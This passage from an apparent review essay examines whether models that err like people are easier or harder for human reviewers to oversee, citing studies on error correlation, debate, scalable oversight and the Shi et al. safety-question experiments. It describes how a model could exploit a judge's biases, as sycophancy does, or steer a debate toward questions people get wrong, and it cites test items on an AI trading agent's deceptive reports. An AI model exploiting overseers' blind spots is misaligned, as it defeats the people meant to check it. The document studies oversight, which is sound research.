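GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent, where the small and much weaker Alpaca came first. But the differences at 99 percent are tiny. The score there depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. People would have given those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with only one or two points between the two models. These expectations are also a small language model's estimates of what people would believe, and nobody chose tasks for the eight models. The ranking is therefore weak evidence even about the models of 2024, but the calculus example doesn't depend on it.

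### How well people predict a model's failures

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked at why people's expectations go wrong. They argue that people assume a task that is hard for humans is also hard for a model, and they call this human projection:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the model exactly as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. People got 67 percent right on average and ChatGPT got 82 percent, but ChatGPT failed no more often on problems that people found hard. Participants who had to predict its answers still lowered their estimate of its chances by about three percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of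 people who failed a problem. When predicting another person's answers, they lowered it by six or seven points.

This supports Schneier and Sanders, since people already have expectations that would fit a model with human-like failures. More exposure to models may not be enough to correct those expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

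Looking human makes the problem worse when the errors are not human-like. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI. Humans did better on the grade-school problems and the AI did better on the high-school ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the high-school problems. When the AI had a name, "Morgan", and a human-like logo, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it both types. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", only 15 percent did. An earlier and larger round also found less overuse of the black box, but no increase in the share of people who chose the best policy. A developer could therefore reduce the mismatch by making a model's errors more human-like or its presentation less so, and changing the presentation is much easier.

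### Two kinds of predictability

Calling a model's errors predictable can mean that people know which features of a prompt shift its answers, or that they know when a particular answer is wrong. Most of the evidence that models have human-like biases shows only that researchers can predict these shifts.

Researchers can measure a bias by comparing the model's answers with its answers to a neutral control prompt, but a reviewer usually has only one prompt and one answer. Suppose the prompt mentions 87 percent and the model recommends spending 60 percent of a budget. Without that number, the model might have recommended 40 percent or still recommended 60, and the reviewer can't tell which from the average shift that researchers measured.

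Knowing about anchoring still helps the reviewer decide where to look. Suppose one file in five contains a misleading number, and the model errs on 30 percent of those files and 10 percent of the rest, for an overall error rate of 14 percent. A reviewer with time to check a fifth of the files will find 43 percent of the errors by choosing the files with misleading numbers, but only 20 percent by choosing at random. The model is still right on 70 percent of the files with misleading numbers, and the reviewer can't tell which ones just from knowing about anchoring, so each answer has to be checked.

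Sometimes the reviewer can create a control prompt by deleting the misleading number, or rewording the facts, and asking again. I think human-like biases help most here, because decades of psychology provide a list of features worth varying. The method works even if the model doesn't err in the same direction as people, so rewording losses as gains would expose Kraishan's reversed framing effect as well as an ordinary one. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways, since a machine won't lose patience. That exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next, but it is less useful against anchoring, because every answer may be biased in the same direction if the misleading number stays in the file.

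Without a control, reviewers often can't tell that an answer is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who each oversaw a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, on six tasks. Two tasks contained a silent defect, two contained a blatant one, and two had no defect. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), participants felt confident even as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. Participants who knew the programming language better were better overseers, but those who often delegated work to AI were not. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

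Software can supply some of this missing knowledge. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) describes a tool that uses the probability a model assigns to each piece of a prompt to flag likely errors before the model answers. It gave a usable signal on five sets of test questions, including some about idioms and metaphors. The tool needs access to the model's probabilities, which reviewers don't have if they see only the finished answer. It also doesn't require errors to resemble human ones, so better tools like this would weaken the argument for making models err like people.

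### Whether people notice familiar biases in a machine

Knowing about human biases doesn't help reviewers much if they can't recognise them. People are poor at seeing bias in their own judgement, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. If reviewers also expect machines to be objective, they might overlook a bias in a model that they would notice in a colleague.

The blind spot seems to be less of a problem than one might think. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan and colleagues asked people to judge how far bias had affected a series of decisions. People saw more bias in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, and were more likely to correct the algorithm's. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* adds that this happened even when the "algorithm's" ratings were really the participants' own, and when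 the researchers paid a bonus for matching another participant's judgment of bias. Participants detected bias in algorithms trained on their decisions about as well as in other people. Celiktutan and colleagues also found that the people most prone to the blind spot were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

This is good evidence that people can recognise a shared bias once they think it belongs to something else. But participants in the experiments answered direct questions about bias, and the questions concerned attributes such as race that most people know to be suspect. Someone reviewing a cost estimate isn't asked about bias, and an old quote in the file looks like legitimate information. It is unknown whether the same effect would help with anchoring or framing.

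Evidence also suggests that people expect machines to be impartial. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* cites several studies in which people considered algorithms more objective and less biased than humans. In *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. These expectations can change depending on what people compare AI with. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 respondents. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less worried about discrimination by AI. Telling reviewers that a model "errs like a person" could therefore make its errors seem less serious.

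A biased algorithm can also influence people without their realising it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had shifted their answers by the same amount. *Michael is better than Mehmet* describes a hiring experiment in which participants who used a systematically biased system relied on it about as much as others relied on a system that made unsystematic errors. Some participants corrected the biased system's scores without noticing that its errors followed a pattern. A regular pattern helps only reviewers who notice it, and a person looking at a few cases may not.

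The best reply to this objection is that many institutional checks don't depend on anyone noticing a bias. A bookkeeper's totals can reveal an error even if the bookkeeper didn't notice making it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses another such safeguard, withholding information that might bias a decision, for algorithms as well as for people and institutions. An overseer could remove a contractor's first quote from a file before either the model or the reviewer reads it, so that neither could anchor on it. The overseer has to know in advance which information to withhold, and would lose any real evidence the quote contained. But if the model's biases are familiar, it is easier to decide what to withhold, even if reviewers would not have caught the resulting errors.

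### Equal accuracy, different errors

A direct test would give reviewers two sets of answers, one with human-like errors and one with equally many, equally serious errors that are not human-like, and count how many they caught in each. No published experiment appears to have done this. Two experiments held accuracy fixed and varied how human the errors were, but they measured trust and use rather than error detection.

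Dreyfuss and Raux ran their experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice by matching each question to a prepared answer. When the match is wrong, a parent gets a good answer to a different question. Someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy might read about where to install one, or about brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to misunderstand the question in the first way. The researchers showed 905 people three useful answers and then two useless ones, and varied only how reasonable the useless ones were. Beliefs about Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent more after unreasonable errors than after reasonable ones. When then offered a link to the chatbot or a link to articles, 39 percent of those who saw unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of those who saw reasonable ones.

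Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear difference in people's willingness to use an AI tool that failed on easy tasks and one that failed on hard tasks. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. It failed either on the simplest diagrams, which is less human-like, or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance, but they reduced people's stated expectations of AI somewhat more.

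Even a clear effect on trust would not show that human-like errors make oversight easier. Dewey's two groups saw equally useless answers, so the extra trust after reasonable errors had little basis in the chatbot's performance, and a reviewer with that extra trust might check less. Bonezzi (2022) found that people overestimate how well they understand the way a decision was made, more so for human decision-makers than for algorithms, partly because they project their own thinking onto other people. A model that errs like a person might give its reviewers the same false sense of understanding.

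Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a tool's failures depend on whether the failures fit their prior expectations and how clearly they can see where the tool fails. People readily rely on a calculator, even though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. Human-like errors would let people form accurate expectations from fewer examples, but long experience or an obvious pattern of failures could also make their expectations accurate. To separate these explanations, Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment that independently varies the difficulty of the failed tasks and how easy the pattern of failures is to spot. They expect a hidden pattern to reduce reliance more than an unfamiliar one. Asking participants in the same experiment to find the errors would test the case for human-like mistakes much more directly than any study so far.

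## The case that shared biases compound human error

Reviewers often check an answer by comparing it with the one they would have given. If the model shares a reviewer's bias, the two answers will match and the reviewer will mistake the error for sound judgement. A correct answer may even look wrong. In the earlier problem about a test for a rare condition, the right answer was about 8 percent. A reviewer who neglects the base rate expects a figure near 90 percent, and will approve an answer of 90 percent and reject one of 8 percent. If the developer trains the model on such feedback, the model will learn the reviewer's error.

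*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, self-control, the right intentions, and "epistemic access", which means knowing enough about a risk to act on it. A reviewer who shares the model's bias may have the other three but lacks epistemic access, because the model's biased answer doesn't look wrong to them. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that developers build many AI systems to overcome the flaws of human experts, who then have to oversee those systems.

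### Human judgement as the weak point

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) made an early case for treating human bias as a weak point of oversight. Nobody can write down human values as a set of rules, so they expected developers to teach values to AI systems by asking people many questions. The answers would contain people's cognitive biases. They argued that people will not change as algorithms do, so better machine learning would only reproduce the biased answers more faithfully.

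They expected the problem to grow as systems improved, because a more capable system can give plausible answers whose errors are hard to see. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system that learns only from people's verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

Irving and Askell discuss debate as a possible remedy. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each trained to win, and a person picks the winner. If the judge has a bias but will correct it once someone points it out, an honest debater can point it out and win. If the judge welcomes claims that reinforce the bias, the debater who exploits it wins. Debate would therefore make good judges better and bad judges worse, perhaps with a threshold of ability between them. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition and don't know which side of it people are on.

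Two informal tests of the idea used human experts as the debaters. In one, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the expert who was lying. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never realised it. In the other, the judge could ask questions, and every judge picked the honest expert. Two informal debates are very little evidence, and a misunderstanding is not a cognitive bias. But a bias that the honest expert doesn't know about could mislead a judge in the same way.

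Adding judges helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong. If eleven people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time. If a bias lowers each person's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only 25 percent of the time. With 101 people, that falls to about 2 percent.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, also separates random errors from systematic ones. Scalable oversight means supervising a model on tasks the supervisor couldn't do unaided. Repeating a question can average out random errors, but a person who is systematically wrong about it will give the same wrong answer each time, so a debate between models has to settle it through other questions. The debaters might also learn to steer toward questions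 people get wrong. A judge who errs on 1 percent of everyday questions could then err on most of the questions in a debate.

Under the proposal, the debater attacking a claim could overwrite a small share of the judge's answers, so a claim could win only if the argument for it survived that many errors. Estimating how large the share should be is difficult when nobody knows the right answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, put "biased and context-sensitive judgement" first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

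In a debate, a model can exploit a judge's bias without sharing it, by giving answers that appeal to that bias, much as a sycophantic model gives answers that suit the user's opinion. The effect on the judge is the same as if the model shared the bias, but the remedy differs, because removing the bias from the model's own judgement would not stop it from exploiting the judge's.

### Training can leave the errors that reviewers miss

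*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI agents used for safety research could make errors that people overlook. People often can't tell whether a conclusion in this research is right. Training on human approval discourages the errors that raters notice, so those that remain will tend to be ones that people miss.

Suppose a model makes 100 strange errors and 100 familiar ones in 1,000 answers, and raters catch 90 percent of the strange errors and 30 percent of the familiar ones. They catch 120 errors and miss 80. If training removes the share of each kind that raters catch, the model will make 10 strange errors and 70 familiar ones in its next 1,000 answers. Reviewers with the same blind spots will catch 30 of these and miss 50. The model makes fewer errors, but reviewers now catch fewer than four in ten of them, down from six in ten.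 The number of errors caught falls by 75 percent while the number missed falls by only 38 percent, so anyone who judges progress by errors caught will overestimate it.

Collecting more user ratings won't necessarily improve oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users' preferences are a poor guide to what helps them oversee a model, because users like fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

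Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on how training works and don't test the effect on reviewers. Besides human-like errors, they expect agents to make "alien mistakes", such as naming a test file in a way that reveals its purpose to the model under test, and they think reviewers may struggle to spot those too. On their account, making errors less human-like would not by itself make them easier to catch.

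### Whether models amplify biases and pass them on

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models conceal their biases, exaggerate human ones, become more biased with each generation and pass their biases on to the people who use them. Those people's decisions then enter the text and ratings used to train the next model, which compounds the bias.

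The evidence is strongest for concealed bias. Several studies have found that models which reject prejudice when asked directly still show it in indirect tests, so an overseer learns little by asking a model whether it is biased. In the dialect study that Resnik also cites, models read the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. They were more likely to give speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them and sentence them to death. The comparison is convincing because only the dialect changed. But most of the evidence that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite concerns social biases like this one, not anchoring or framing.

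Some of the best evidence that models amplify human cognitive biases comes from Cheung and colleagues, who compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas and found that the models preferred inaction more strongly. However, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings on models' moral judgements don't hold up.

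Language models do not generally amplify cognitive biases either. In Lou and Sun's study, GPT-4 was less strongly anchored than people were, and it avoided the errors people make on Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite biases that models don't seem to have learned from people, including a preference for text written by other models. These biases support their claim that models do more than mirror their training data, but not the claim that shared bias makes errors harder to catch, because a reviewer who doesn't share the preference is more likely to notice it.

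The claim that bias grows with each model generation is weak for cognitive biases. The studies behind it concern social categories, dialect, judgements from faces and biases toward invented groups. Larger models gave fewer biased answers in *The Bias is in the Details*. A larger model is not always a newer one, but the puzzle errors in OpenAI's models also vanished within a generation. However, Bini and colleagues found that newer models' preferences were more human-like, which fits the claim.

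Marin-Llobet and colleagues rely on one hiring study for their claim that bias passes from models to users. Participants followed a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If that holds elsewhere, reviewers might more easily catch a model that exaggerates a bias enough than one whose bias matches their own. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite no evidence that the bias then passes from users to the next model through its training data.

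Such a loop doesn't have to grow without limit. Let h be people's bias before they use a model, a the factor by which a model multiplies the bias in its training data, and t the share of the model's bias that users add to their own. If all the training data come from users, the model's bias approaches

ah / (1 − at)

as long as at is less than 1. With h = 10, a = 1.5 and t = 0.2, the first model has a bias of 15 and later ones level off at about 21. If users took on 70 percent of the model's bias, at would be 1.05 and the bias would keep growing. The loop is therefore a serious concern for biases that models exaggerate and users readily adopt, but much less so for biases that models reduce.

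### How often the model and the reviewer are both wrong

The cost of shared errors can be calculated from three numbers: the model's error rate e₁, the reviewer's error rate e₂, and the correlation between their errors. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share e₁e₂ of questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call anything above that product "excess joint error", which is the covariance of the two sets of errors. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the errors, √(e₁(1 − e₁)) and √(e₂(1 − e₂)), gives the error correlation φ, or phi. Rearranging gives

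P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + φ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If the human and the model are each wrong on 20 percent of questions, the probability that both are wrong on the same question is 0.04 + 0.16φ, where φ is the correlation between their errors. The table gives the results for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match.

| Phi | Both wrong | Model's errors that the reviewer gets right | Questions on which they disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
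|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% | 32.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 47% | 18.9% | 13.0% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 32% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |

Shi and colleagues measured a phi of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models. As phi rises, the reviewer and the model disagree less often, which could easily be mistaken for improvement in the model. Their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. At a phi of 1, an answer that both accept is no more likely to be right than the model's answer alone.

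The model and the reviewer can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate of the two is wrong, so with these error rates the share can't exceed 20 percent. When the error rates differ, phi can't reach 1. If the model errs on 10 percent of questions and the reviewer on 30 percent, the highest possible phi is about 0.51, which occurs when the reviewer is also wrong on every question the model gets wrong. A moderate phi can therefore mean that the reviewer is no help.

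Phi can be positive even if the reviewer and the model share no bias, because some questions are hard for everyone. Suppose neither errs on the easier half of the questions, and each errs independently on 40 percent of the harder half. Each then has an error rate of 20 percent, and both are wrong on 8 percent of all questions, which gives a phi of 0.25. Making the model's judgement less human-like would not remove that overlap. On questions with many possible answers, shared bias is more harmful than shared difficulty because it pushes both toward the same wrong answer. If the question is just hard, they may give different wrong answers, and the reviewer can then see that something is wrong.

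These figures apply when the reviewer and the model answer separately. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may move toward it, so a phi measured from separate answers will usually understate how often such a reviewer misses the model's errors.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Many judgements are estimates, such as a cost or a probability, and a manager might average a model's estimate with their own. Averaging reduces random error but leaves any bias that the estimates have in common. If n judges share a bias b and each also has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of their average is

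b² + σ²/n

With a bias of 10 and noise of 10, one judge has a mean squared error of 100 + 100 = 200. Averaging two judges with the same bias reduces the error to 100 + 50 = 150. Averaging a hundred reduces it to 101, and adding more can never bring it below 100. But if one judge has a bias of +10 and another has a bias of −10, the biases cancel and the average of the two has an error of 50, lower than any number of judges with the same bias could achieve.

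A model with a reversed bias, such as the reversed framing effect that Kraishan found, could therefore be a better second opinion than one with human biases. It could even be better than an unbiased model. Averaging the person's estimate with that of an equally noisy unbiased model gives an error of 75, compared with 50 for the model with the opposite bias, although the unbiased model is more accurate alone. Opposite biases also make errors easier to notice, because the two estimates will differ by 20 on average, which gives the manager a reason to look again. Two estimates with the same bias differ only through noise.

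The benefit depends on the size of the reversed bias. If the person's bias is +10 and the model's is −30, their average has a bias of −10 and an error of 150, no better than if the model had shared the person's bias. Kraishan didn't test people on the same scenarios, so it is unknown how nearly the framing effects would cancel. On anchoring, Kraishan's models erred in the same direction as people do, so averaging a model's answer with that of a person who had seen the same anchor would leave much of the bias in place.

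Asking more models has similar limits. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated answers from one model are nearly identical, and different models still have substantially correlated errors. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models disagreed with the human reference answer on 38, 8 and 4 questions in three test sets, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question per set. Some of those questions may have been hard, but a vote among the models would have got every one wrong.

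### The reply from measurement

People who think human-like errors help oversight can accept these formulas, because the harm depends on how much errors actually overlap and on what reviewers do, both of which researchers can measure. The overlap varies by task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four models on synthetic legal evidence and found a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.34 between a person's correct answers and a model's, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. A model that learned from human text can still err on different questions from the person checking it.

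How reviewers check answers can matter as much as phi, the correlation between their errors and the model's. Suppose the reviewer and the model each get 20 percent of questions wrong. A reviewer who accepts every answer lets through all of the model's errors, whatever phi is. A reviewer who answers each question before seeing the model's answer, and correctly resolves every disagreement, lets through only the errors on questions both got wrong. At a phi of 0.41, those are 10.6 percent of all questions, so this reviewer still removes nearly half of the model's errors.

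Familiar errors may also be easier to look for, which could make up for their being harder to recognise. In the earlier example of files with misleading numbers, knowing about anchoring raised the share of errors within the reviewer's reach from 20 to 43 percent. If the reviewer then recognises errors at the rates in the table above, they catch 16 percent of unfamiliar errors at a phi of 0 (20 percent reached, 80 percent of those recognised) and 20 percent of familiar errors at a phi of 0.41 (43 percent reached, 47 percent of those recognised). At a phi of 0.60, they catch 14 percent of familiar errors, which is less than the 16 percent for unfamiliar ones.

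## Whether people and models err on the same questions

How much a shared bias weakens human oversight depends on how often the overseer and the model get the same questions wrong. Total scores can't show this, because two judges who each get 80 of 100 questions right may miss the same 20 questions or have no mistake in common. Researchers therefore give people and models the same questions and compare the results question by question.

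### Error consistency

Counting how often two judges are right or wrong together isn't enough, because accurate judges agree a lot by chance. If each is right 95 percent of the time and nothing connects their mistakes, they will still be right or wrong together on about 90 percent of questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which removes this chance agreement:

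κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which two judges are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent. It equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' accuracies.

Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 68 percent. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, observed agreement is 80 percent and κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as expected by chance, 1 means the two err on exactly the same questions, and a negative value means they tend to err on different ones.

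When a person and a model are equally accurate, κ equals phi, the correlation between their errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ can then be read as a rate of copying. A κ of 0.375 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on 37.5 percent of the questions and answered the rest independently.

Like phi, κ can't reach 1 when the judges differ in accuracy, so it can be low even when the person misses every question the model misses. It is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and few experiments with people include that many questions.

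Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition, asking people and 16 neural networks to name the objects in altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were with each other, but for two of the three kinds of picture, the error consistency between networks and people was close to zero. More recent vision models err more like people, with consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025). The networks in the 2020 study learned from labelled pictures, not human writing, so there was less reason to expect human errors from them than from a language model.

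### Errors on safety questions

The most relevant evidence for oversight comes from Shi and colleagues, who put 3,957 questions from eight datasets to 416 people recruited online. Some questions showed a conversation and asked whether an AI assistant was being deceptive. Others described a household task and asked whether a robot should refuse it. The rest tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgement about bias. The study treated the three people who answered each question as a committee and used their most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered the same questions.

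The committees were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22 percent of the questions, compared with the 13 percent expected if their errors were independent. Observed agreement was 71.8 percent and agreement expected by chance was 53.8 percent, so κ was about 0.39. People were right on 76 percent of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 37 percent of those it got wrong. They could still have corrected more than a third of its errors. Someone who always knew which to trust would have been right on 78.0 percent of the questions.

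The phi values given earlier, 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between the two models, come from the questions set aside for testing. Gemini was therefore a poorer check on Sonnet than people were, despite being slightly more accurate than people. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

These figures probably don't carry over to everyday work. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, because there is little to gain from combining two judges if one is nearly perfect. Most reviewers also work alone, and the committees did better than individuals on some tasks. On questions about cultural knowledge, committees were right 71.0 percent of the time and individual raters 60.2 percent.

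Some of the overlap may come from the answer key. On a fifth of the questions, the "right" answer was whichever of two replies a user had preferred, and the raters couldn't see the earlier parts of that user's conversation. If the missing context explained the preference, people and models would have chosen the other reply for the same good reason, and the study would have counted this as a shared error.

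People and Sonnet may have erred on different questions largely because they need different amounts of evidence before calling something unsafe or deceptive. On clearly specified household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. We would expect this pattern if people simply refused more readily. On reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet was quicker to call a report deceptive. It wrongly did so on 31 reports that people judged correctly, while the reverse happened on only two, but it also caught four deceptive reports that people missed. A developer could therefore get part of the benefit of adding a human reviewer by adjusting the model's threshold instead.

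### Raters who had a model's help

Shi and colleagues also collected answers from people helped by a model. In one method, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, and the rater chose one. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table gives the committees' results with and without help.

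| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Right where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Right where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Phi implied by these figures | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.68 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the committees corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, their errors overlapped with Sonnet's about as much as Gemini's errors did. A developer who looked only at the first row might conclude that Gemini's help had improved oversight.

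Raters couldn't see how Sonnet ranked its suggestions, so deference to its top-ranked answer doesn't fully explain the fall. On the deception questions, when the suggestion Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, only 11 percent of the raters who picked a suggestion picked the right one, compared with about 33 percent expected from choosing at random among the three. The wording of Sonnet's reasons may have steered them. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that people of the user's demographic were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive. Sonnet judged it honest and presented the correct reading only as something "one could argue". Two of the three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the assistant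 honest.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the answers with and without help in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Only 11 people gave the unassisted answers for the household tasks, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have affected the result. For two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so their suggestions may have contained different errors from the answers in the comparison. Still, the fall was large and about the same size with both methods.

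### Knowing whose answer to use

Reaching the 78.0 percent figure requires knowing when to trust the person and when to trust the model. Shi and colleagues tried to build rules for this, mostly by comparing how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the rules' accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the more accurate of the two sources.

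The rules failed because confidence only weakly indicated who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 68 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for agreement among the three people. Asking a model the same question several times didn't solve the problem either. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and a rule that favoured consistent answers chose that answer over a correct human one.

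### Similar mistakes on different puzzles

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and models err on abstract puzzles and what kinds of mistakes they make. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The study used answers from more than 1,700 people and from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

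To find a rule that could have produced a wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that carries out the correct rule. A language model proposed small edits to the program, and the researchers kept an edited version only if its output matched the wrong answer to within a cell or two. The versions they kept accounted for about half of the human errors and between 51 and 63 percent of the errors in each model setting.

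In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the odd shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. About 21 percent of the human errors that the method could explain came from rules like this, which fit only some of the examples. On the 56 puzzles that people and every model setting sometimes got wrong, the same share was 20 percent for GPT-OSS at low effort and 40 percent for Qwen.

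People and models also both oversimplified. The programs that reproduced human errors on the main set of puzzles were 19 percent shorter than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs, but it shortened them by only 5 percent when the researchers used it to reproduce correct answers. For the models, the extra shortening ranged from 12 percent for Qwen to 29 percent for GPT-OSS at low effort. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, or settling for a good enough answer instead of searching for the best one.

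They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish human errors from model errors by the edits needed to reproduce them. Given one error of each kind, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 68 to 77 percent of the time for GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, when it solved fewer puzzles than people. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, both of which solved more puzzles than people, the rate was 57 to 63 percent and not reliably better than guessing. The stronger models' errors therefore look more like human errors, at least by this measure. However, these models also made far fewer errors, which left less training data, and the classifiers were given only a rough description of each edit.

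Even so, people and models mostly failed on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates on the 400 puzzles and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34. Between model settings it was 0.49 to 0.82, although some of those pairs were the same model at different levels of effort. A person who settles for a partial rule on one puzzle may easily solve another on which a model made that mistake.

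The method can replace or remove steps in the correct program but can't add any, so the half of errors it couldn't explain probably includes those in which a person or model invented an overcomplicated rule. The evidence that people and models both tend to oversimplify is therefore stronger for the errors the method explained than for errors in general.

### How far the overlap depends on the task

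On other tasks, people and models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 questions that required inferring an explanation, and found a correlation of 0.67 between people's accuracy on a question and the share of models that got it right. People were right 82.5 percent of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8 percent on those it got wrong. Difficulty alone could explain the second figure, because it is just below chance and a strong shared bias toward the wrong answer should have pushed it much lower.

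In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem raised or lowered the accuracy of both people and models. People's errors were too consistent for inattention or guessing to explain them all.

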